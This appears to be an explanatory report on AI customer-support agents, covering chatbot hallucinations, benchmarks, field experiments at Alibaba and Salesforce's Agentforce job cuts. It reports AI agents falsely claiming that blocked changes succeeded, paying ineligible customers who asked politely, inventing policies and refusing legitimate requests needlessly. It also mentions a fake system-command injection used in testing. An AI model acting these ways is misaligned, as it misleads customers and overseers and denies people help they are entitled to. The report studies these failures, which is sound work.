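Researchers call a false or unsupported statement from a language model a hallucination. Goldman's article mentions Air Canada's chatbot as an earlier example, but only Cursor's case is clearly one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted answer that nobody had compared with the policy page would explain the facts equally well. The difference affects the repair, because a company can correct a bad script once, but a language model writes each answer anew and can make mistakes on questions nobody foresaw.

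Cursor's customers asked such a question. The company was still investigating the logouts, so probably no help page explained them. The model probably gave a reason that software companies often give, since many subscriptions limit the number of devices. Evidently nothing checked the email against the company's real policies before it went out. The email would not have alerted staff either, because a polite, definite answer looks the same whether it is true or false, and the contact counts as resolved if the customer accepts it.

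*Context2Agent Bench* produced this failure on purpose. Seven AI models each built a support agent from an invented company's documents, after the researchers had deleted the clause naming the team in charge of exporting audit logs. A careful agent would have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Six of the seven agents failed every ticket that depended on the missing clause. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, marked as no longer applicable, and told customers that this team had their requests. Deleting clauses from two rules lowered the success rate by a median of 15 percentage points. Adding old drafts with visible dates had no such effect, although real companies also keep contradictory pages without dates.

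Chatbots in live service can also go wrong when their documents have gaps. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a field test of a Korean financial chatbot. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers as containing errors. Experts examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 hallucinations, which implies that about 22% of all the answers contained one. In 29% of the confirmed cases, the chatbot had answered although its documents did not contain the answer. In another 37%, it had added details or opinions that the documents did not support. Only a fifth contradicted the documents.

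A model that refuses more readily invents less, but it also turns away customers it could have helped. In a separate 404-question trial by Cho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times and answered 14 times without evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused only three times but answered 44 times without evidence. Both models are now old, but the trade-off affects staffing because each needless refusal is likely to lead the customer to contact staff.

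### Citations and fixed rules

A company can require the bot to cite a passage for every rule it gives, and have a program block any answer without a citation. That would probably have stopped Cursor's email. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a set of documents. Two of 15 answers from NotebookLM, which is built around citations, contained hallucinations, compared with six of 15 from ChatGPT and four of ten from Gemini. Forty answers are too few for precise rates, but the gap is large.

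A bot can cite a page and still misstate what it says. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page in the same message that contradicted it. A program can at least check that a quotation appears in the source. *Context2Agent Bench* applied this check to the AI model that diagnosed failures in its test, rejecting any rule the model claimed to have found unless the quotation matched exactly. The check still accepts a genuine quotation from an outdated page. On the test's invented airline, agents that held all the necessary rules resolved about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three when they also held six or more outdated versions.

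Refunds and eligibility are better left to ordinary program code, which can refuse a payment however the customer asks. In the same airline test, ineligible customers politely asked the agents to skip a rule, such as the 72-hour limit on cancellations. About nine in ten agents paid, even when they had been given the rule. None paid when a ticket contained a fake system command ordering a $500 credit. Most of the few that refused the polite requests had to work through a checklist of conditions before paying.

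Code that controls payments does not control what the bot tells customers. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on simulated company systems that blocked every change. In most tasks, the system returned an error saying that nothing had changed. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false statement about an action or a record, typically that the blocked change had gone through. Another 93 contained a promise, date or credit that no record supported. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a customer who relied on such a message could have a legal claim even though no money had moved.

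The same tests included six tasks on refunds and orders, which each model attempted three times. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in those 18 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 committed 12, although their violation rates over the whole benchmark were almost the same. A company choosing a model to handle refunds would learn little from an overall score.

### A second model that checks

Some designs pass each draft answer to another language model, which compares it with the documents before the customer sees it. Cho and colleagues measured how well models do this on a set of answers, half of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the 12 standard models they compared, caught 84% of the wrong answers and flagged about 11% of the correct ones.

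Those rates look less reassuring when most answers are correct. Suppose a bot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. The checker would stop 42 of the wrong answers and miss eight, but it would also stop about 106 correct ones. If staff reviewed everything it stopped, they would check nearly 150 answers to find 42 errors, which would use up part of the time the bot was meant to save.

Hallucination checkers often raise false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reviewed 606 alarms about AI answers to medical questions. It found that 284 were real hallucinations, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the rest came from differences between sources or versions of the guidelines. Two-thirds of the real errors changed a numerical threshold or the strength or logic of a recommendation. A similar error in customer support would be a wrong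 refund deadline, which is hard to spot because the rest of the answer is right.

The commercial models that Cho and colleagues tested as checkers were good at spotting needless refusals but often failed to accept justified ones. A smaller model that the researchers trained on their own examples, with explanations, performed better overall, so a company may do better with a small checker trained on its own policies than with a larger general one.

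### When a person steps in

Escalation rules usually respond to something the customer does. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs that can check conversations, includes a rule requiring a handover once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. In the fictional bank built by Shi and colleagues, the agent may transfer a customer who has asked for a person four times. These rules help customers who are stuck, but not customers who believe a false answer. Moffatt had no reason to complain until the airline refused the refund.

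Escalating too readily wastes staff time. In one task in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a company had removed a service from a customer's plan by mistake. The policy was to restore the service and close the case, but when the customer asked about the reason, most models sent the finished case to a manager. Support can also fail to escalate when it should. Albumentations (2026) describes four rounds with OpenAI's support in which the replies repeated general terms, never checked the customer's account and never offered a handover. The writer inferred from the style of the replies that an AI agent was answering.

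*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that in the Alibaba experiment, staff who took over preserved the quality of service when a problem was beyond the AI, but were less effective once the customer was already upset. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to offer customers a way to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

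Reviewing a random sample of contacts can find errors that nobody complains about. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that a developer had experts recheck the forms its AI agents filled in for a 2.5% sample of healthcare calls. In two periods in late 2025, 0.58% and 0.44% of the checked calls needed at least one correction. These are the developer's own figures, and they cover only what the software recorded on the form, not everything it told the caller.

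Reviewers who read only a small sample of contacts are slow to find rare errors. If they read 2.5% of contacts and a bot has given a false rule to ten customers, there is a 22% chance that they have seen it. The chance passes one-half only when the bot has given the rule to 28 customers. Reviewers could improve those odds by reading more of the answers that cite no document or that concern a sudden new fault.

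A company that finds an error still has to put it right. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how AI agents recover from their own mistakes, asks reviewers whether the agent told the user about the error before correcting it, whether the user agreed to the correction, and whether the agent described its actions truthfully. When a bot has invented a rule, the company should also search its records for everyone else who received the same answer and write to them.

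### Courts, regulators and newer models

Regulators and courts have since moved in the same direction as the Canadian tribunal. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes a ruling of 9 June 2026 in which a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google argued that users can check the sources and know AI can be wrong. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The case concerned publishers whom Google's AI had associated with scams, so it is not a precedent on refunds. However, Google's defence resembles Air Canada's argument about the linked page.

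On 18 November 2026 New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance on how existing law applies to AI. A business can be responsible for a refund policy its chatbot invents, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility," said Anne Callinan, the commission's deputy chair. Lawyers elsewhere still start from the Canadian case, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) do for South African companies in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

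Support bots still invent rules. In October 2026 tests by Sadon and colleagues, 40% of answered runs contained some violation, and the four best models had rates of 22% to 24%. The designers built the tasks to tempt the models, so these figures overstate the rate in ordinary contacts. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

It is harder to tell whether the error rate in live service has fallen, because measured rates depend heavily on who counts the errors and how. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. Buyers therefore learn very little from a vendor's error rate unless the vendor also states the standard used.

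### Staff get things wrong too

Human advisers also give wrong answers. In a comparison on 30 questions about office documents, *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found that three human annotators were less accurate than AI agents. Even when the annotators received the right pages, they took about four times as long and were about 28% less accurate in relative terms. This is good evidence that AI can look things up better than people can. But the annotators were not trained advisers, and the comparison did not test what people do when the documents have no answer. An adviser at Cursor who knew of no device limit might have asked a colleague instead of making one up.

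Moffatt's case gives the reply some support. The employee on the phone could have mentioned the rule on late requests, but there is no evidence that they did. A customer who relied on a false answer from that employee might well have had the same claim against the airline.

A bot can give the same false rule to everyone who asks, while a human adviser's misunderstanding reaches only the customers that adviser serves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes a New York Times report that Cursor's bot told several customers about the invented device limit. A company can correct a bot for everyone at once, which is quicker than retraining hundreds of people, but it has to hear about the error first. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences in public, so Anysphere heard within days. Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's error almost three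 months after the conversation, once Moffatt had sent in a screenshot.

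## Field studies: AI that assists support staff and AI that meets customers first

Cursor's customers would probably never have heard of a one-device rule if an employee had read the bot's email before it went out. At some companies, AI suggests a reply and an employee decides whether to send it. Others let an AI agent answer first and bring in staff when it gets stuck. Researchers have studied both arrangements with real customers and problems, which the simulated tests lack.

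### An assistant for technical support

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant for support staff at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Their data cover 5,172 people, some employed by subcontractors, who answered technical questions by chat. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, followed each chat and suggested replies that staff could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who already had it with those who did not.

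In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Staff finished each chat sooner, handled more chats per hour and solved a slightly larger share of them. The least experienced and least skilled gained about 30%. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

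Customers also wrote to staff in a friendlier tone and asked for a supervisor less often. Fewer staff quit, and most of the drop was among newer staff. Keeping new recruits is a gain for employers because support staff regularly deal with hostile customers, and many in outsourced centres work nights to cover American office hours.

### Why new staff gained most

A language model trained on past chats from good and bad advisers can learn what the good ones do, such as which question they ask first, and suggest it to everyone. The suggestions show newcomers methods that veterans already use and that would otherwise take months to pick up.

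Staff who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, but this alone is weak evidence, because keen employees may both follow advice and improve for other reasons. Software outages provide better evidence. During outages, staff who had used the assistant still resolved more issues per hour than they had before they got it, and the gain was larger for those who had used it more, so they had evidently learned something from it. In their chats, less skilled staff also began to write more like skilled ones, and staff outside the United States in particular became more fluent in English.

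The assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, perhaps because staff already knew how to handle the common ones. Companies usually give AI agents the common requests first, so assistants and agents overlap less than one might expect. If an agent took over those requests, the remaining staff would spend more of their day on the problems where the assistant helped most.

### What a 15% gain means for staffing

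If staff resolve 15% more issues per hour, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours. That doesn't mean a company can employ 13% fewer people, even apart from the need to cover the busiest half-hours. In the study, a person still read every suggestion and remained responsible for every chat, so it did not test AI working without that oversight.

The size of the saving also depends on who is on the team. Suppose newcomers and veterans each resolve half the issues, and the assistant makes newcomers 30% more productive and leaves veterans unchanged. Total hours fall by about 12%, all of it in the newcomers' half. If the company then dismissed the newcomers, it would lose most of the software's benefit and have no one gaining the experience to replace the veterans.

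The best-performing staff followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop writing their own answers, future models will have fewer good examples to learn from, especially for new problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay staff for the data they provide.

They also say their data cannot show how the assistant affects jobs, because they studied one company and did not observe wages, total demand for staff or the skills of new recruits. A company whose novices become productive sooner might hire more novices, or it might use their chats to build software that replaces them. The first draft of the study dates from April 2023, so the assistant is also several generations behind current models.

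### The same idea at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 fairly new support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Alibaba randomly chose which workers got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Workers could change or ignore the suggested text. The chats concerned returns, refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees.

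Because workers could ignore the assistant, the researchers calculated the effects of having access to it and of using it separately. The lottery determined only who had access, so they worked out the effect of use from the effect of access. For example, if access shortened chats by 4% on average and workers used the assistant in half of their chats, then using it shortened a chat by about 8%. Directly comparing chats with and without AI text would be misleading, because workers choose when to use it and may do so mainly for easy cases.

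The assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Customers seem to have liked the service better without getting more of their problems solved. The result may differ from the software company's because refunds on Taobao follow a fairly standard procedure, so a better-written message usually leads to the same outcome, while in technical support a good suggestion can supply the answer.

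The assistant worked mainly at the start of the chat, but the conversation changed right through to the end. Workers replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just agreed.

Workers whose ratings had been lowest before the experiment gained most, as at the software company. Ratings for the top fifth fell and more of their customers came back within three days, even though the average across all workers improved. Taobao's workers handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly in its later stages. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well, but they did not test this.

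AI suggestions can also work badly when the customer has already had a bad experience. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas on AI suggestions in online chat. Ni and colleagues report that the suggestions improved reply speed and customers' mood, but that the effect depended on why customers had come and on their earlier experience with a chatbot. When software answers first, staff receive the customers it has just failed to help.

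### An AI agent takes the standard chats

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* tested that arrangement, also on Taobao, from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. The 345 workers in one group handled every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI agent that answered standard requests, and they handled all other chats themselves. Each chat had an assigned worker who could take over at any time, and a monitoring program called that worker in when it detected trouble. The researchers compared each group with its own record from the previous two weeks.

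Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study were standard enough for the AI agent. On these chats, the average time from start to finish fell by 16.8%, and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from no change to a rise of about five points. The rise was significant when the researchers analyzed the data by the hour instead of by the day.

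Human agents set a low standard for comparison in this study. Overall, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, and people had handled most of those chats. Some of those customers may have come back only to ask where their refund was.

The AI agent finished 35% of its chats without a person. The table compares chats with each kind of ending to similar chats that a person handled from the start.

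| How the chat ended | Share of the AI agent's chats | Duration | Rating (out of 5) | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | no significant change |
| Program found the request too hard and called staff | 44% | 21% longer | no significant change | no significant change |
| Program detected frustration or doubt and called staff | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
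| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (weak evidence) |

The paper reports changes in duration of 64.6%, 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5%, but these are changes on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them into ordinary percentages, which makes the largest saving much smaller.

Only the chats that the AI agent finished alone saved time. Every kind of handover made the chat longer than if a person had answered at once. The average chat on Taobao lasted 462 seconds, so a 21% increase is about a minute and a half, slightly above the most that Siddiqui and Perera assumed for a failed call in their simulation. These times are the customer's, not the worker's. The AI agent wrote part of each conversation before the handover, but when a request was too hard for it, the worker still conducted about 65% of the exchanges. It is therefore unclear how much staff time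 such a chat saves, and supervising the AI agent also takes time.

The breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall comparison. Workers were randomly assigned to get the AI agent, but how each chat would end could not be assigned in advance, so the researchers matched each chat with a similar one from the other group, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Requests that the AI agent could finish alone were probably easier in ways that these characteristics miss, so the true saving may be smaller than 48%.

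When the monitoring program called workers in to help a frustrated customer, they replied more slowly than after other handovers, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though they were no less polite or sympathetic. The researchers suggest that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. The program usually alerted them late, after frustration had built up, whereas workers who stepped in unprompted did so earlier and kept trying. Earlier alerts would probably help. So would having more people watch the chats, but that would use up some of the time the AI agent saves.

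Workers with an AI agent also did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves. Those chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, chat time fell by about 3%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Alibaba used the reduced workload to give other customers more attention rather than to cut its payroll. Its workers were freelancers paid per chat, and during the experiment they earned the volume-based pay for standard chats even when the AI agent did the work. Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

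A staffing plan based on these results would be modest, because the AI agent finished about a third of the 5.8% of chats it could take, or roughly 2% of all chats. AI agents have improved a great deal since August 2024, so a repeat of the experiment today would probably include many more chats. The results on handovers may hold for longer, since they concern how people behave after a machine fails a customer.

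*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* cites a 2023 study of a call centre in which voice software reduced complaints in some cases, but speech-recognition errors sent more callers to staff and left customers worse off.

### Experiments that assigned the customers

Alibaba's lottery assigned workers, but researchers have also assigned customers at random in online shops, in experiments about buying rather than complaints. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested seven uses of AI at a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse.

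Customers in the comparison group had no live help before buying, so the chatbot did not replace staff or save them time. In a supplementary test against replies written by people, Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in sales. They also tested software that translated live chats between customers and staff, and customers' reported satisfaction rose by 5.2%. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

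*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent called Javo with shops' own chat staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, software randomly assigned visitors to Javo or a person between May and September 2026. Among visitors who sent at least one message, 11.26% of those assigned to Javo and 11.20% of those assigned to staff bought, booked or became a serious lead. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. Visitors saw who was offering the chat before deciding whether to start one, so the two groups of customers may have differed.

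Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. That would once have reduced sales, judging by a 2019 experiment on loan renewals that Tannenbaum describes. Chatbots that did not disclose they were chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but when they disclosed it at the start, purchases fell by more than 79%. People may have become used to chatbots since then, or may mind a chatbot less when it helps them choose a sofa than when it calls them about a loan.

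Sales are easier to count than solved problems. A shopper who gets a poor answer can buy elsewhere, but a customer whose parcel is missing has to contact support again. Only the Alibaba experiments measured whether customers did so.

### Choosing between a bot and a queue

In those experiments the company decided who answered. When customers can choose, many avoid the chatbot, even if it would save them time. For *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) first asked 400 people about a recent contact with a company. Of those who had used a chatbot, 77–79% said they had waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who had talked to staff. But they recalled that the chatbot had solved the problem only 34–42% of the time, compared with 79–87% for staff. These figures rely on memory, and the two groups may have had different problems.

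A chatbot that may pass the customer on is a gatekeeper, like the front-line staff in Dada and colleagues' model. A customer who only wanted to save time would compare two averages:

$$T_{\text{staff}} = w + s \qquad\qquad T_{\text{bot}} = b + (1-p)(w' + s)$$

Here *w* is the wait for a member of staff, *s* the length of the conversation with them, *b* the time spent with the bot, *p* the chance that the bot solves the problem, and *w′* the wait for staff after the bot has failed. If every stage lasts 20 seconds, going straight to staff takes 40 seconds. Starting with the bot also takes 40 seconds on average if it succeeds half the time, but only 30 if it succeeds three times in four, in which case a customer in a hurry should choose the bot.

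Kagan and colleagues gave participants 33 such choices, varying the bot's success rate, the time it took and the wait after it failed. Participants then had to sit through three of their choices in real time before they could leave, so a bad choice could delay them. In each set of 11 choices, a participant who cared only about minimising waiting would pick the bot 5.5 times on average.

The researchers first removed features that could make people dislike a bot. Participants chose between two unnamed options, one with a single wait and one with two stages, with no uncertainty about either. They chose the two-stage option only about 4.4 times out of 11. People dislike being passed on, even when they know exactly how long the process will take. Fewer people chose the two-stage option when the second stage might or might not happen. Calling the options "chatbot" and "live agent" made people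 even less likely to choose the bot, but only when the waits were long.

Labeling an agent as a chatbot did not by itself affect participants' choices. In a preliminary test, they tried a chatbot and a person who took equally long, and 56 of 113 chose the person for the next round. Their dislike of bots therefore seems to come largely from the way bots usually fail and hand customers over to staff. However, the experiment may understate the dislike of software itself, because the share choosing the bot fell by another seven percentage points when research assistants played the staff in a live chat.

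Two changes reduced the avoidance. Showing participants the average total time for both options led them to choose the bot more often when waits were long, by up to 20 points, but made no significant difference when waits were short. With short waits, participants were more willing to use a bot that admitted when it could not solve a problem than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. A bot like Cursor's, which confidently explained a fault it knew nothing about, may therefore drive customers to staff as well as mislead them.

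Participants also chose the bot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. Kagan and colleagues used this finding to model a support queue in which customers whose problems the bot couldn't solve wait 10% less than those who went straight to staff. More customers then try the bot, and it solves some of their problems, so the company needs fewer staff. The modelled saving in staffing costs reached 11.5% to 14.7%, and up to 19.7% when the company also showed waiting times and was open about the bot's limits. The saving was largest when the bot solved half of the requests and the queue was of moderate length. If the queue is short, people go straight to staff whatever the company does, and if it is very long, they try the bot anyway.

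This experiment does not show these savings in a real support centre. Its waits lasted seconds, and its participants came from an American online panel and had no real problem to solve. The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, emphasizes that a company that expects customers to pick the fastest option will choose the wrong staffing level and spend more than it planned.

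### What customers say

In the largest recent survey, Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to customer-service managers, questioned 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. While 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact. Gartner analyst Eric Keller blames bad experiences for the gap. They are probably part of the reason, but the 49% were answering a hypothetical question, and some had presumably contacted companies that had no chatbot, so the gap doesn't measure how many customers avoided one.

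Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. They were predicting their own behavior, and the experiments did not track what disappointed customers did the next time they had a problem. Kagan and colleagues found that participants who had used chatbots in daily life chose the bot more often than those who had not. But people who had very bad experiences with chatbots may have stopped using them, making them less likely to count as users.

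Gartner reports that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot during their latest contact, so they are not avoiding AI in general. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. An outside tool can explain a warranty but usually cannot see the account or pay a refund, so customers who need those things still have to contact the company. The company never sees the problems that the outside tool solves, so its containment and resolution rates don't include them.

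Gartner reports that half of the customers said contacts were easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% called being able to reach a person essential. These answers are compatible, because customers can want that option without using it. Customers who were unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. This fits the laboratory result that people are more willing to try a bot when the wait after it fails is shorter. Neither result shows how many customers would switch to a person.

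Parloa (2026) is less reliable evidence. The German-founded company, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a poll of 1,001 American adults about automated service. In it, 53.6% said they had tried to get round a chatbot or phone menu. Of those, 43.9% had shouted "human" or "person" into the phone and 17% had sworn at it. The poll also found that 55.5% would give an automated system less than three minutes before asking for a person.

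Parloa calls the poll independent, but many of the questions concern phone menus and older bots, which its products are meant to replace, so it benefits if respondents dislike them. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, noted the commercial interest, but the headline goes beyond the figures. Nearly a third of respondents said they would change brands to avoid being put on hold, and 34.9% had changed brands after bad service of any kind. Neither figure measures how many people left because of an AI.

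Customers' behavior in the experiments suggests that their complaint was narrower than a failure to get answers. Low ratings did not come with more repeat contacts in the chats that Alibaba's AI agent finished alone, and higher ratings did not come with fewer repeat contacts in Ni and colleagues' experiment. Dislike still matters, because a company wants customers to like its service as well as get an answer.

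In Parloa's poll, 85% of respondents said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Such a system is hard to refuse, and the question leaves out what happens when it fails. Nine in ten is also a higher success rate than customers recalled for human advisers in Kagan and colleagues' survey.

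## Salesforce and Uber: job cuts that went ahead

Salesforce, an American company whose software helps businesses keep track of their customers, used its AI agent to reduce its support staff, whereas Alibaba used the time its agent saved to give other customers more attention. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that the support team had shrunk from about 9,000 people to about 5,000. The company has published a great deal about the agent, which it sells to other companies as Agentforce. In July 2026 Uber cut about 10% of its customer-service jobs and also cited AI, but it gave few details.

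### Salesforce's case

Agentforce has answered customers on Salesforce's help site since October 2024. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that by September 2025 it had held about 1.5 million conversations, about as many as staff, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores. According to Burleigh (2025) in Fortune, support costs had fallen by 17% since around the start of the year. On these figures, Salesforce needed 4,000 fewer support staff to keep customers as happy as before.

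Salesforce moved some of the displaced support staff into sales, consulting and customer success (the team that helps clients get more out of the software), according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. In July 2025 the company had told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that 500 support engineers had moved to other work. If nobody else moved after that, about 3,500 jobs disappeared through dismissals or attrition.

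In an interview a month before the podcast, Benioff had argued that AI agents were not reliable enough to automate jobs fully (Kahn, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*). The two positions are compatible, because a company can automate part of everyone's job and give the remaining work to fewer people, though Burleigh calls the podcast statement a change of tune.

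### How Agentforce answers a customer

When a customer types a question on the help site, Agentforce searches about 740,000 articles and other documents, taking into account the customer's history and the products they use. It sends the most relevant passages to an OpenAI language model, which writes the reply. For Japanese customers, the software translates the question into English, runs the search and translates the answer back. When a customer reports an outage, it sends an apology and passes the report to the engineers.

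Salesforce says it first tested its AI agent in a four-week pilot with 200 logged-in users. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that the agent had 126 conversations in the first week, few enough for the team to read every one. By July 2025 it was having about 45,000 a week.

The project team found faults that a test with simulated customers could easily have missed. Agentforce struggled to pick the right article from the many on the site about resetting passwords, so Salesforce deleted outdated pages and merged duplicates. The team had also given Agentforce a list of competitors not to discuss. Microsoft was on the list, so Agentforce refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. The team replaced the list with a single instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

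At first, only 1% of conversations went to staff, and Slowey's colleagues congratulated one another. Then they read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the software kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach staff, and the share rose to about 5%. Joe Inzerillo, the chief digital officer, said satisfaction rose too, and that the AI agent and staff got better results together than either did alone. Salesforce has since put the share at 4% and says it does not aim to lower it.

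This is unusually direct evidence against using the containment rate to measure service quality, because the company's best rate coincided with service that its own managers considered terrible. Yet Inzerillo made a similar mistake when he described the new results. He said the vast majority of the 95% of conversations that stayed with the software were solved, although the company's own resolution rate at the time was 84%.

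### Half the conversations and 5% fewer cases

Benioff's figures imply that Agentforce had taken over about half of the support team's work. The results Salesforce released two months earlier suggest a much smaller share. Agentforce had held more than a million conversations since its launch, but the number of support cases, the requests that customers log for staff to deal with, had fallen by only 5%. In a team of 9,000, a 5% fall in work frees about 450 people. That is close to the 500 engineers Salesforce had moved by then, but it does not explain a cut of 4,000.

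Most conversations with Agentforce probably replaced a search of the help site rather than a request to staff. Salesforce reports that the site gets over 60 million visits a year and that staff receive around two million support requests. Five per cent of those requests is 100,000 a year, or 75,000 over the nine months. On that rough basis, Agentforce spared staff about one case for every 13 conversations.

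Conversations with staff also involve far more work than a typical support contact. If 5,000 to 9,000 people held 1.5 million conversations in nine months, each held between 19 and 33 a month, or roughly one or two each working day. An adviser whose contacts take eight minutes could handle about 900 a month. Benioff's comparison counts a conversation about a forgotten password and an investigation into a failed integration as one each, even though Salesforce's engineers evidently spend hours on some problems.

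However, the 5% probably understates the effect. The number of cases would normally grow with the business, and Salesforce's revenue grew by less than 10% a year for six consecutive quarters before picking up (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). If cases would otherwise have grown by 10%, the true reduction was about 14%, close to the 17% fall in costs.

A 44% cut in staff needs a further explanation. Agentforce may have taken over many more cases after July, or the remaining engineers may have become faster by using AI tools themselves. The team may also have been larger than the company needed, and slow revenue growth gave Salesforce a reason to reduce it. Some of the cut might therefore have happened without AI, but probably not all of it, since cases and costs both fell.

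### The 2026 figures

Salesforce has kept reporting totals, and they are hard to reconcile. The table lists those from VentureBeat, Mitchell and Salesforce's own accounts, along with the May 2026 figure from the company's earnings call, which Fisher (2026) reports in *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*.

| Date | Agentforce conversations | Conversations or cases handled by staff | Share Agentforce resolved |
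|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | over 1 million | no figure | 84% |
| September 2025 | about 1.5 million | about 1.5 million | no figure |
| After September 2025 | over 1.7 million | 1.3 million | 76% |
| May 2026 | 4 million | about 2 million | no figure |
| After May 2026 | over 5 million | no figure | 63% |

A running total cannot fall, so the 1.5 million and 1.3 million figures for staff must count different things. Salesforce describes the smaller number as "more complex cases", while Benioff spoke of conversations. Fisher reports that the May 2026 total covers 15 months, but Agentforce had been on the help site for 19. If staff did handle two million contacts in 15 months, they averaged about 133,000 a month, a fifth fewer than Benioff's 2025 figures imply. A team cut by 44% would then have about 40% more contacts per person. Staff may manage this if the AI agent collects the details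 first, but the load would be heavier if the remaining contacts are also the harder ones.

The resolution rate fell as use grew. If the 76% and the 63% are both running averages calculated in the same way, Agentforce resolved about 56% of the conversations after the first 1.7 million. The rate could have fallen without the software getting worse. Salesforce had added a phone line and more languages, and customers with harder questions may have started to use Agentforce. The company may also have begun to count resolutions more strictly.

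Salesforce counts any conversation that ends without a handoff to a person as resolved, and separately records the cases in which a customer confirms that the answer worked. This is a generous measure, equivalent to the containment rate and slightly looser than Intercom's rule for Fin.

The published rates do not quite fit the definition either. In July 2025, 84% of conversations were resolved and 5% were passed to staff, which left 11% in neither group. That share later rose to 19%. Tableau, a data-analysis company that Salesforce owns, gives both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" in the same paragraph of its account of the project. This does not suggest that Salesforce invented its figures, but a client would need to ask which conversations each one covers before using them to plan staffing.

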